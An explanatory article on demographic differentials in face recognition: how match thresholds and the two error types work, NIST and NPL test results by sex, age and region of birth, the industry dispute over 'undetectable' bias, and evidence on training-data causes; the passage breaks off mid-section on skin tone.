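# Face recognition errors by skin colour, sex and age, and their consequences in policing and medicine

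## How face recognition decides on a match, and the two kinds of error

Face recognition software compares images of faces and scores how alike they are, so that a person or a machine can judge whether they show the same individual. People use it to unlock their phones, airports use it at boarding gates, and police forces use it to identify faces from security cameras. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found that most had error rates that differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

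In policing, the error people fear most is a wrong match, which can lead police to suspect or detain an innocent person. Medicine uses a different kind of software, which reads X-rays, scans and photographs for signs of disease. There the more harmful error is often a miss, because a sick patient whom the software classes as healthy may go untreated. The two technologies have little in common except their last step, which compares a number with a cut-off.

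### From a photograph to a score

To compare a still from a shop's camera with a police custody photograph, the software first processes each image separately. A detector finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The software then turns and crops the picture so that the landmarks sit in standard positions, and a neural network converts the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) describes one common design, which reduces a camera scene of about two million pixel values to five landmarks, then to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers. Other designs produce shorter or longer embeddings, ranging from 128 to 4,096 numbers among the models in *CipherFace* (2025).

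The network learns to produce those numbers from photographs labelled by person, without written rules for what the numbers should mean. The developer adjusts it until pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Grother and colleagues point out that, in use, the network mostly processes people who were not in its training photographs, so it has no stored representation of any particular individual. It is a general-purpose extractor, and how well it works on a stranger's face depends on how well its training carries over.

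The system compares two embeddings by calculating a similarity score, commonly their cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists of numbers together entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by both lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they are very alike, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

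It is tempting to read 0.96 as a 96% chance that the two pictures show one person. That is wrong, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against it. Developers choose their own scales; some scores run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100, others from 300 to 10,000, and the scale can change between versions of one product. A score acquires a practical meaning only beside a threshold, the value at or above which the system reports a match. (Some systems measure distance instead of similarity, in which case a pair matches when the number is low enough.)

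da Hora objects to the whole procedure. On that view the harm lies in treating closeness between lists of numbers as identity at all, and better accuracy would leave it in place. No count of errors could settle that argument. Most disputes over police use, though, are about how often the method is wrong and about whom.

### One pair, or a whole database

The simplest use of face recognition is one-to-one verification, in which the software compares two images, for example to check a traveller's claim to be the person in a passport. It can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate.

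The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. If three of 100,000 such comparisons reach the threshold, the FMR is 0.00003. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold to give this overall FMR before comparing false matches between groups. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below the threshold. If 20 of 1,000 such comparisons score below the threshold, the FNMR is 2%.

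The false match rate (FMR) measured in a test depends a good deal on how the tester pairs people. Random pairing often matches an old man with a young woman, who are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced false match rates about a hundred times higher than random pairing did. An advertised FMR therefore means little unless the reader knows how the pairs were chosen.

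Police mostly need one-to-many search. An officer submits a probe, the image of the unknown person, and the software searches for it in a gallery, a database of known faces. The simplest software compares the probe with every gallery face and ranks the results by score, and the top results form the candidate list. Some products do not compare the probe with every face, or they adjust each score based on the others, so one-to-one results do not always apply to searches.

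Searches have their own pair of rates:

- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers searches for people who are absent from the gallery, and is the share that still return someone at or above the threshold. If 1,000 such searches produce 20 lists with a name on them, the FPIR is 2%. A list with five wrong people on it counts once, the same as a list with one.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) covers searches for people who are in the gallery, and is the share that fail to return them at or above the threshold. If 30 of 1,000 such searches miss the right entry, the FNIR is 3%.

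A search is harder than a single comparison because the software must give a low score to every wrong face in the gallery, and a bigger gallery means more chances to fail.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers false positives and raises false negatives, though the scores themselves don't change. A false positive, or false match, occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold, so a higher threshold leaves fewer of them. It also rejects more pairs of images of the same person, and each of those rejections is a false negative, or false non-match.

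*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), covers software intended for the Home Office's Strategic Facial Matching service. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched those pictures against a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all police custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people not in it.

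| Threshold | FPIR (wrong person returned) | FNIR (right person missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,860 | 10% | 0% |
| 2,010 | 5% | 0% |
| 2,343 | 1% | 0% |
| 3,052 | 0% | 0% |
| 3,981 | 0% | 0% |
| 6,040 | 0% | 1% |
| 7,727 | 0% | 5% |
| 8,640 | 0% | 10% |

On these photographs, the thresholds in the middle of the table avoided the trade-off. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right person was 3,981, so any threshold in between made no errors. But the photographs were good, in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes. NPL cautions that scores shift with image quality and that a force may have to adjust the threshold. A blurred still from a doorway camera would tend to lower the right person's score, perhaps into the range where wrong people score. The testers also left a pair of identical twins out of the false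 positive count, because the twins' scores against each other were as high as those for two pictures of one person. Even with no errors in 3,914 searches, the true FPIR could be as high as about 1 in 1,300 by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), or somewhat higher, because the same 401 people supplied all the searches.

Whoever runs the system therefore chooses the threshold. According to NIST, operators usually decide what false positive identification rate (FPIR) they can tolerate and set the threshold to match, either to meet a security goal or to keep the number of candidates within what human reviewers can handle.

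The threshold the operator chooses normally applies to everyone. The system cannot adjust it for the person in the probe image, so error rates differ between groups. Suppose the threshold is 3,000, and pairs of different people in one group hardly ever score above 2,500, while such pairs in another group occasionally reach 3,100. Only the second group will then have false matches. NIST calls a gap like this in an error rate a "demographic differential", which it prefers to "bias" because that word already has several other meanings. Among the algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred.

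In many academic studies, researchers choose a separate threshold for each group so that every group has the same false match rate (FMR), and then compare the groups' false non-match rates. This can unintentionally hide the gap in false positives. Grother and colleagues object that this gap is the larger of the two effects, and that almost no working system uses a separate threshold for each group.

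### Searching with a threshold and without one

A police search can run without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, the highest-scoring faces in the gallery, even if the best score is low. NIST gives an example with eight candidates, whose scores range from 3.142 to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search would return only one face.

Using a threshold matters most when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. With a suitably high threshold, the search will usually return nobody. Without one, it returns as many people as the operator asked for, all of them the wrong person, so the FPIR is 100% by definition. The investigator cannot tell from the length of the list whether the person is in the gallery.

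Investigators have reason to search without a threshold, because such a search almost never misses the right person when that person is in the gallery, unless the photograph is poor or the face has aged. But a human must then do all the work of rejecting the wrong people. NIST describes the fixed-length candidate list as the historical norm in law enforcement. For its test, NPL assumed lists of up to 200 candidates in retrospective face recognition, where officers search using a stored image after an event, and up to six when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches on the spot.

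Grother and colleagues call false positive differentials "immaterial" in this mode because the system fills the candidate list regardless. The differentials don't change the number of names, but they can still affect whose names appear. When NPL searched without a threshold for people who were not in the gallery, Black women made up 19% of top candidates and white men 12%, after weighting to give each of six groups, defined by ethnicity and sex, an equal share of the probes.

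Live face recognition, which compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist in real time, needs a threshold. Tens of thousands of people may walk past in a day, and hardly any of them will be on the list. If the system returned its best candidates for every face, operators would have far too many to check.

### Recognising a person, guessing a trait, finding a disease

Much of the public argument about biased face recognition began with two widely cited studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, not face recognition, and found that the programs did poorly on Black women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that press coverage generally failed to distinguish the two, and NIST's researchers have made the same complaint.

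A program that guesses sex, age or mood takes one image and assigns it to a category, or a point on a scale, that its developer built in. NIST calls the wider field face analysis. A recognition program compares two images and reports how similar they are, so the age, sex and ethnicity of both people can affect the result. A high error rate in guessing sex is a fair warning that software can treat groups differently, but it doesn't show how often a police search will return the wrong person.

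Software that detects disease in a medical image is not face recognition either, even when the image shows a face, because it does not identify the patient. Such a program, usually called a classifier, takes one image, such as a chest X-ray, and scores it for a finding such as pneumonia. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports the finding. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones, by the same counting argument as before.

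In X-ray diagnosis, the equivalent of the missed-match rate is the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the classifier labels as having no finding. Suppose a classifier labels 20 of 100 sick women and 10 of 100 sick men this way. Its underdiagnosis rate is 20% for women and 10% for men. The rates differ at the same threshold because the sick women's scores tended to be lower. A demographic differential in face recognition is calculated in the same way.

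### Who bears the error

The harm an error does can range from trivial to severe, depending on the setting. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again, but if it unlocks for a stranger, the owner has a security problem. A casino that mistakes a visitor for a favoured big spender may give that visitor free hospitality at its own expense.

In a retrospective police search, a false positive implicates someone in the gallery, whose photograph the police already held and who may have been nowhere near the crime. When an officer searches a photograph taken in the street, a false positive affects the person photographed. With a live camera, it affects a passer-by. A wrong match can also hurt the victim of the crime, because officers may spend their time on the wrong suspect instead of following the true lead.

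False negatives in policing mostly favour the person the software missed. NPL judges that a missed recognition generally has little effect on the subject of the search, and a guilty subject benefits from it. The people harmed are the victim, whose case may stay unsolved, and anyone the offender harms next. So a police force that raises its threshold protects people who might be wrongly matched but does some harm to a group that seldom overlaps with them, the people who want a crime solved.

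In medicine, the patient whose illness is missed is also the one harmed by the error. A patient sent home ill has no reason to ask for another test, because the result was reassuring. A false alarm also does harm, through worry and further tests, but those tests will often reveal the mistake.

### What studies mean by colour

Studies of these errors seldom measure skin colour. They usually rely on labels that came with the photographs. US police photographs come with a recorded race, which was assigned by a third party in at least one NIST collection. Travel and visa photographs come with only a country of birth. NPL's volunteers stated their own ethnicity. Other researchers rate skin tone from the photographs.

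That last method can be unreliable, although it sounds the most direct. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) used a calibrated colour meter on the cheeks of 345 volunteers, 181 self-identified as Black and 164 as white, and compared the readings with the lightness of the same faces in photographs. A single person's apparent lightness ranged over an average of 38 or 39 units across photographs, while the average difference between the Black and white volunteers was 13. Most of the variation came from the cameras. With one camera, controlled lighting and a grey background for correction, the photographs agreed well with the meter.

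Many studies rate skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Howard and colleagues had volunteers choose their own type, as doctors ask patients to do, and found that these choices predicted measured skin lightness less well than whether the person was Black or white. Computing researchers usually have someone rate a photograph instead, so the rating also depends on the rater's habits. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) cites evidence that the ratings vary with the rater's gender, ethnicity and location.

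A poor measure of skin lightness can also make race look like a cause of errors when it has no effect. Howard and colleagues generated similarity scores that depended on sex, age and skin lightness but not on race, then fitted a standard statistical model to them 1,000 times. With meter readings of lightness, the model selected lightness as a factor in 97.2% of runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness measured from photographs taken with different cameras on different days, it selected race in 99.6% of runs and lightness in 29.2%.

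NIST groups people by country of birth because it lacks finer records, and only uses countries with little recent migration between continents, which rules out France, Britain and the United States. Its figures for people born in Nigeria or Ghana are therefore not figures for Black Londoners. NPL and NIST also group Asian people differently. NPL follows the Metropolitan Police's codes, so its "Asian" category includes Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi volunteers and those of any other Asian background, whereas NIST reports people born in South Asia and East Asia separately.

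## How much error rates differ by skin colour, sex and age

The most quoted figures on this subject come from *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the two MIT studies that tested programs for guessing a person's sex, not for recognising faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and rated every face on the Fitzpatrick scale, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They ran the portraits through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's program guessed the wrong sex for 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, 12.0% of the darker-skinned men, 7.1% of the lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

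A reader could not easily infer a gap that size from IBM's overall error rate of 12.1%. Splitting the results by sex alone would have shown an error rate of 20.3% for women, still well below that of the group with the highest rate.

The press often reported the 34.7% as a statistic about face recognition. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, in reply to critics, rightly calls this a mistake.

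### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues measured the equivalent effects in recognition itself. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. The border pictures were lower quality than the rest.

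False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. With the application portraits, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe, though several algorithms from China had low rates on East Asian faces. With the mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian Americans, whose order depended on sex and the algorithm. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and collections, but sex made less difference than race.

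Most of these findings came from one-to-one comparisons. For searches, NIST used a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women. That result is the most directly relevant to policing.

### The current one-to-one test

NIST has kept testing new algorithms since then. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports more than 350 submissions to the one-to-one test.

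To test for false matches, NIST pairs good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST measures each group's false match rate (FMR) at the threshold that gives the algorithm an overall FMR of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000.

NIST gives the example of a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics. It falsely matches two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons. For two different Nigerian women over 65, the rate is about 1 in 72, roughly 220 times as high.

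It helps to cross that gap one trait at a time, using the detailed rates that Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, presented for the same algorithm:

| Group | False matches, about 1 in | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men, 20–35 | 16,000 | – |
| Nigerian men, 20–35 | 2,800 | 6 times higher |
| Nigerian women, 20–35 | 850 | 3 times higher |
| Nigerian women, over 65 | 72 | 12 times higher |

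Age affects the false match rate here more than birthplace or sex does, so a study that reported only "Africans" and "Europeans" would miss most of the gap. Even the young Polish men are falsely matched at twice the overall set rate of 3 in 100,000, presumably because that figure also covers pairs who are less alike.

How the groups rank depends on the algorithm. In the same talk, Grother asked whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, and showed results for one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Its rate was about 1 in 76,000 for Chinese men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 150 for Indian women over 65. The second rate is about 500 times the first, a wider gap than for the Innovatrics algorithm, and a different group had the lowest rate.

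### The current search test

In the one-to-many test, NIST searches for adult men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, eight groups in all. It uses 858,098 probes, which are photographs of the kind an official takes for a visa, to search a gallery of 727,975 lower-quality border-crossing pictures of about 350,000 people. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a wrong person about once in 500, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2%. It then measures the other groups' rates at the same threshold.

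NIST charted 38 algorithms this way in December 2025. The table shows part of that chart as rounded percentages. Each figure covers searches for women who were not in the gallery, and gives the share in which the top wrong match was a woman from the same region.

| Algorithm | East Asia | South Asia | West Africa | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 010 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Megvii 003 | 0.3% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
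| Rank One 015 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Paravision 012 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Clearview AI 000 | 6% | 3% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Recognito 001 | 40% | 25% | 13% | 0.1% |

Rank One's algorithm returns a wrong person about equally often for West African and Eastern European women, but about ten times as often for East Asian women. Megvii's algorithm performs well on East Asian women but badly on South Asian women. Recognito's returns a wrong person in two out of five searches for an East Asian woman who isn't in the database.

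The rows with high error rates are more typical than those with low ones. For 32 of the 38 algorithms, the rate for East Asian women was at least about ten times the 0.2% setting, and the median was about 8%, or forty times the setting. East Asian women are often light-skinned, so these figures don't rank groups by skin darkness.

Part of the gap arises because the gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more than three times as many chances to hit someone similar. If the rate rises in proportion to those chances, equal numbers would cut the median gap from forty times to about twelve times. For West African women, equal numbers would widen the gap, because the gallery has only 10,675 of them. NIST estimates that the underlying false match rate is about 60 times higher for West African women than for Eastern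 European women with one algorithm, and about 4 times higher with another. NIST also warns that the search rates do not apply to other galleries, though they allow a fair comparison of algorithms on this one.

### Reducing the gaps to one number

NIST publishes two summary measures that let a buyer compare 38 algorithms across eight groups more quickly than a chart would. An international standard on demographic testing requires both measures.

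One measure is the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. A value of 1 would mean that all groups had the same rate. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. For the four Idemia figures in the table, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, and its fourth root is about 0.38. The worst rate is 0.5, so the measure is 0.5 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.3. For Clearview AI, the product is 27 and its fourth root is about 2.3, so the measure is 6 ÷ 2.3, which gives 2.6. Including the four groups of men raises the measure to about 2.1 for Idemia and 6.0 for Clearview AI.

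The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes account of every group, not just the worst. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) gives a formula equivalent to dividing the sum of the differences between every pair of groups by the number of groups times the sum of their rates. Zero means equality, and values near 1 mean that one group suffers nearly all the errors. Idemia's six differences add up to 1.0 and its four rates to 1.6, so its coefficient is 1.0 ÷ (4 × 1.6), about 0.16. Clearview AI's is 19.1 ÷ (4 × 14.3), about 0.33.

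Both measures are relative, which is convenient but also a weakness, because an algorithm that wrongly matched half of every group would get a perfect score on both. Neither measure shows which group has the highest error rate. For a police force in a city with many South Asian residents, knowing which group that is should matter more than the average spread.

### Children and old people

NIST's search table includes only adults and doesn't break them down by age, the trait that made the most difference in the Innovatrics example. In an older study, Grother and colleagues (2019) found that false positives were higher in the elderly and in children, with the largest effects in the oldest and youngest people and the smallest in middle age. Women over 65 often have the highest false match rates of any group, according to an annex to that study (NIST, 2019).

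*Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022) gives a full breakdown for one search algorithm, which Canon submitted in October 2021. The gallery held 1.6 million border photographs. At the threshold used, men aged 30 to 45 had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%.

| Age | Women and girls | Men and boys |
|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 3.05% | 1.07% |
| 15–18 | 2.79% | 0.69% |
| 18–21 | 2.48% | 0.47% |
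| 21–30 | 1.73% | 0.26% |
| 30–45 | 0.88% | 0.10% |
| 45–60 | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Over 60 | 1.24% | 0.06% |

When the person searched for was not in the database, a search for a girl of 12 to 15 returned a wrong person about 30 times as often as a search for a man of 30 to 45. The error rate fell steadily through the teens and twenties, so the rate for an 18-year-old was still much closer to a child's than to a middle-aged adult's. Female rates were higher than male rates at every age, by a factor of about three in the youngest group and 20 in the oldest.

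Old age matters far less in this table than in the Innovatrics comparisons. Women over 60 have a higher error rate than women in their fifties but a lower one than women in their twenties, and men over 60 have almost the lowest rate of all. The design of the tests could explain some of this, though results from one algorithm aren't enough to be sure. The one-to-one test always pairs people of the same age group, whereas a search compares a person with everyone in the gallery. If the gallery contains few old people, an old person has few chances to be mistaken for another.

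There is less data on children under 12, whom neither the Canon breakdown nor the Innovatrics rates cover. Grother quoted Apple, which puts the chance of a stranger unlocking a phone with its Face ID system at about 1 in a million, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

### Missed matches

False negative rates differ much less between groups than false positive rates do. Grother and colleagues found that the gaps were often below a factor of three and varied from one algorithm to the next, without the broad pattern seen in false positives.

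A false negative happens when two photographs of the same person look different, which can happen to anybody who has aged, turned away or been badly photographed. This is now rare with decent photographs, which leaves little room for a large absolute gap between groups. Biometric Update reports that even Iris ID, a company whose best placing in the one-to-one test was 112th, missed just 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs at a threshold giving a false match rate of one in a million. A false positive happens when two people's faces look alike to the software, and NIST finds that this occurs even in pristine images.

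Photo quality can change which group has the highest false negative rate. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found that Black and white people had the lowest rates in mugshots, which police took with equipment designed to photograph people of all races well. Asian people and American Indians had higher rates. In the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the higher rates, especially older people. NIST says such differences can arise when poor lighting underexposes dark skin, when harsh exposure washes out fair skin, or when a camera that nobody adjusts for height photographs very tall or short people at an angle.

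NIST's current false negative test therefore uses lower-quality pictures than its false match test. It compares airport entry photographs with good reference portraits and reports the rates by region of birth. But the people in these pictures were still standing in front of an official camera. Dim stills from a shop doorway could produce more misses, and a wider gap between dark and fair skin, than these tables show.

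Grother summarised the 2019 findings as showing higher rates of both false matches and misses in women than in men. A group whose scores all run high should instead have many false matches and few misses.

### The dispute over "undetectable" differences

The industry's answer to these findings rests on the word "undetectable" in the 2019 study. Grother and colleagues used it to describe differences in false positive rates between groups for some developers' highly accurate search algorithms. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, turned this into a headline finding that the most accurate identification algorithms have undetectable differences between groups. The Security Industry Association extended the claim to "the most accurate technologies" in general. It counted six suppliers with no detectable gap, including firms that served the FBI and US border control,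 and argued that bias could not be inherent in a technology if some products lacked it.

That last inference is sound, and the newer data partly support it. Idemia's algorithm has error rates between 0.2% and 0.5% for the four groups of women, a much narrower spread than most of its competitors have. The company is also among the most accurate. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security announced top results in NIST's latest search benchmark. NIST observed in 2019 that the most equitable search algorithms also ranked among the most accurate.

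"Undetectable" is too strong for the current figures, though. Across all eight groups, Idemia's error rates range from about 0.06% for Eastern European men to about 0.5% for South Asian and West African women, a factor of eight. Another Idemia algorithm on the same chart has a similar spread, but Eastern European men have the highest rate, about 0.5%, and East Asian men the lowest, about 0.05%. These rates are small, but a test with hundreds of thousands of searches can easily detect the differences.

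High accuracy does not guarantee a small gap between groups either. Biometric Update lists Paravision, CloudWalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate developers in the one-to-one test. Yet Paravision's search algorithm returned a wrong person about twenty times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and the other two companies made the one-to-one algorithms with gaps of 220 and 500 times. NIST concluded in December 2025 that some developers had addressed the differentials since 2019, but that the error rates of leading algorithms still generally differed between groups.

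The Security Industry Association also argues that the ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even when both rates are tiny. In one of the 2019 examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, or one error in a thousand, and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was still ten times the rate for white men. Of 116 algorithms that NIST tested on mugshots, only four had a rate above 1% for any group by sex or race.

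That is reassuring for unlocking a phone, but much less so for a search. NIST replies that the errors add up across the gallery. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a search through 1,000 similar faces has a 63% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An operator would choose a stricter threshold for such a search, which lowers the false match rate for everyone but does not necessarily bring the groups' rates closer together. Algorithms that adjust their scores to the gallery can avoid this build-up.

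The trade body's best technical point is that mislabelled data or different photographic conditions may explain the high error rate for people born in Somalia. One of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms in 2019 had a false match rate of about 1% for them and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, whose ethnic majority the Security Industry Association describes as closely related. The association may well be right, because if the records list one person under two names, a correct match between them counts as a false one. But problems with the Somali data can't explain the large gaps that remain in NIST's current search test, which includes no Somalis.

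Other critics say that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that its images don't cover every kind of flaw, but replies that false positive rates differ between groups even when the images have no flaws. Poor images may widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm. Grother has since shown that very low resolution can itself produce high similarity scores between images of different people, so errors could be more frequent in street footage than in laboratory tests.

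### Asking a language model to compare faces

A newer way to compare two faces is to show them to a multimodal language model, which takes pictures as well as text. Öztürk and colleagues tested nine open models of this kind, all fairly small (2 to 8 billion parameters). They gave each model two pictures, asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person, and used the answer as the similarity score. They dropped one model because it only ever gave two different scores.

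They report accuracy as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Random guessing would give 50%. The best model was FaceLLM-8B, the only one with special training on faces. Its equal error rate was 5.1% on IJB-C, a collection with many pictures of each person, and 29.5% on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which has fewer pictures per person and equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups. All the models were much less accurate than dedicated face recognition systems.

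The group with the highest error rate depended on the set of photographs. On IJB-C, white people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight remaining models, the reverse of the usual finding. On RFW, African faces had the highest rate in all eight. FaceLLM-8B, for example, had a rate of 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian faces. Differences between men and women, which could be measured only on IJB-C, were smaller than those between ethnic groups.

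The equal error rate is calculated at a separate threshold for each group, a practice that Grother and colleagues had criticised in earlier academic work. With a single threshold for everyone, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate on RFW was nearly five times higher for the worst-off group than for the best-off.

The benchmark also contains a real example of the weakness in the summary measures. Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient on RFW, a nearly perfect 0.02, but its equal error rate was 49.2%. Its error rates were similar for all four groups because it did little better than guessing on any of them.

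## Why error rates differ between groups, and whether better training closes the gap

The 2019 NIST study by Grother and colleagues measured the gaps in error rates between groups but did not analyze their causes or relate errors to skin tone. Later studies explain a good part of the gaps, and the causes differ for false positives and false negatives.

### How strangers end up close together

NIST suggests that false positive gaps can arise when the training data contain too few faces from a group. The reason lies in how training separates people. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method called ArcFace, which gives each person in the training set a reference point among the embeddings. For each photograph, training adjusts the network to move the embedding towards the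 right person's point and away from everyone else's.

Training pushes a photograph away from each wrong person, and the push grows exponentially with their similarity. At the settings Linghu and colleagues used, the push is about 600 times as strong for a wrong person with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the photograph as for one with 0.4, because e^(64 × 0.1) ≈ 602. So almost all of what the network learns about telling people apart comes from the lookalikes in its training set.

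If the training set has few people from a group, each of them has few lookalikes in the set. The system can then succeed in training by placing the whole group's embeddings in one small region, far from everyone else's, without learning the features that distinguish the group's members. When the finished system compares two strangers from that group, both embeddings fall in that region, so their similarity score is higher than it would be for two strangers from a well-represented group.

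Even a small shift in scores can greatly raise a group's false match rate (FMR). Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve and the threshold accepts 3 in 100,000 pairs as matches. If one group's scores run half a standard deviation higher, its FMR is about 7 times as high. If they run a full standard deviation higher, it is about 43 times as high. Real scores only roughly follow a bell curve, but a strict threshold still sits far out in the tail, where a slight shift multiplies the errors.

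### Evidence from training data

Grother and colleagues found that many algorithms built in China lacked the raised false positive rates on East Asian faces that algorithms from elsewhere had, and a few did better on East Asian faces than on white ones. Megvii's low rate for East Asian women in NIST's current search test fits this pattern. Training data may explain the difference, but a developer's location is only a rough guide to the data it used, and Grother and colleagues allow that something else in the development process could be responsible.

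Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained the same network on every combination of four racial groups. The pictures came from a collection of 1.25 million, with 7,000 people from each group. They also trained the network on MS1MV3, a collection of about 5 million pictures that is 76.3% Caucasian and 2.6% Indian. They tested each version on RFW, the set of photo pairs from four ethnic groups on which the language models did badly. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

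| Group tested | Trained on all four groups equally | Trained without this group | Trained on MS1MV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.85 | 83.05 | 96.75 |
| Asian | 94.37 | 85.60 | 96.42 |
| Caucasian | 96.97 | 92.08 | 99.02 |
| Indian | 95.48 | 92.05 | 97.32 |

Leaving a group out of the training data sharply raised the error rate on that group's faces. For African faces, the rate more than tripled, from about 5% to 17%. Kolla and Savadamuthu attribute this partly to African faces being less similar, by the network's measure, to the other groups' faces than those were to one another, so training on the other groups carried over poorly.

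Balanced training still did not produce equal accuracy. The error rate was 5.6% for Asian faces and 3.0% for Caucasian faces. The larger, unbalanced collection made the network more accurate for every group, including Indians. The gap between Asian and Caucasian faces stayed at 2.6 percentage points, but because both error rates fell, the Asian rate went from about 1.9 times the Caucasian rate to about 3.7 times. Whether the larger collection made the network fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by the difference between the error rates or by their ratio.

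These accuracy figures use a separate threshold for each group and mix the two kinds of error, so they are a poor guide to false matches at a shared threshold. Kolla and Savadamuthu also measured the distance between embeddings at which each group had an FMR of 0.1%. This distance was greatest for whichever group the network had trained on, as the crowding explanation predicts. With MS1MV3 it was greatest for Caucasians, and with balanced training it was similar for all four groups. Balanced training may therefore narrow the gap in false positives more than the table suggests.

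The subsets of test photographs differ in more than race, which makes their error rates harder to compare. Only 1.62% of the African subset are women, compared with 26% to 32% of the other subsets, and women tend to have more false matches. The Asian pictures also had the lowest average quality and the African ones the highest. Similar experiments can also produce opposite results. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) reports that a network trained without any white faces was still more accurate on white faces than on Black or East Asian ones. Kolla and Savadamuthu used the same training and test collections, but when they left white faces out of training, their network did worst on white faces.

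Two other studies question whether demographically balanced training data is the right target. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) describes a network that told African Americans apart at least as well as white Americans, although the makers of its training data had not tried to balance it. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) reports that adding pictures of people already in the collection could raise accuracy across racial groups more than adding new people.

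### Whether dark skin itself causes false matches

News reports have often said that face recognition gets less accurate as skin gets darker. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reviews experiments by Krishnapriya and colleagues, who tested this within one group, African American men. Using MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs, they selected pairs of different men whose similarity scores were just above a threshold that gives one false match in 10,000, and compared them with pairs from the middle of the score range. Three people rated the skin tone of each face from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

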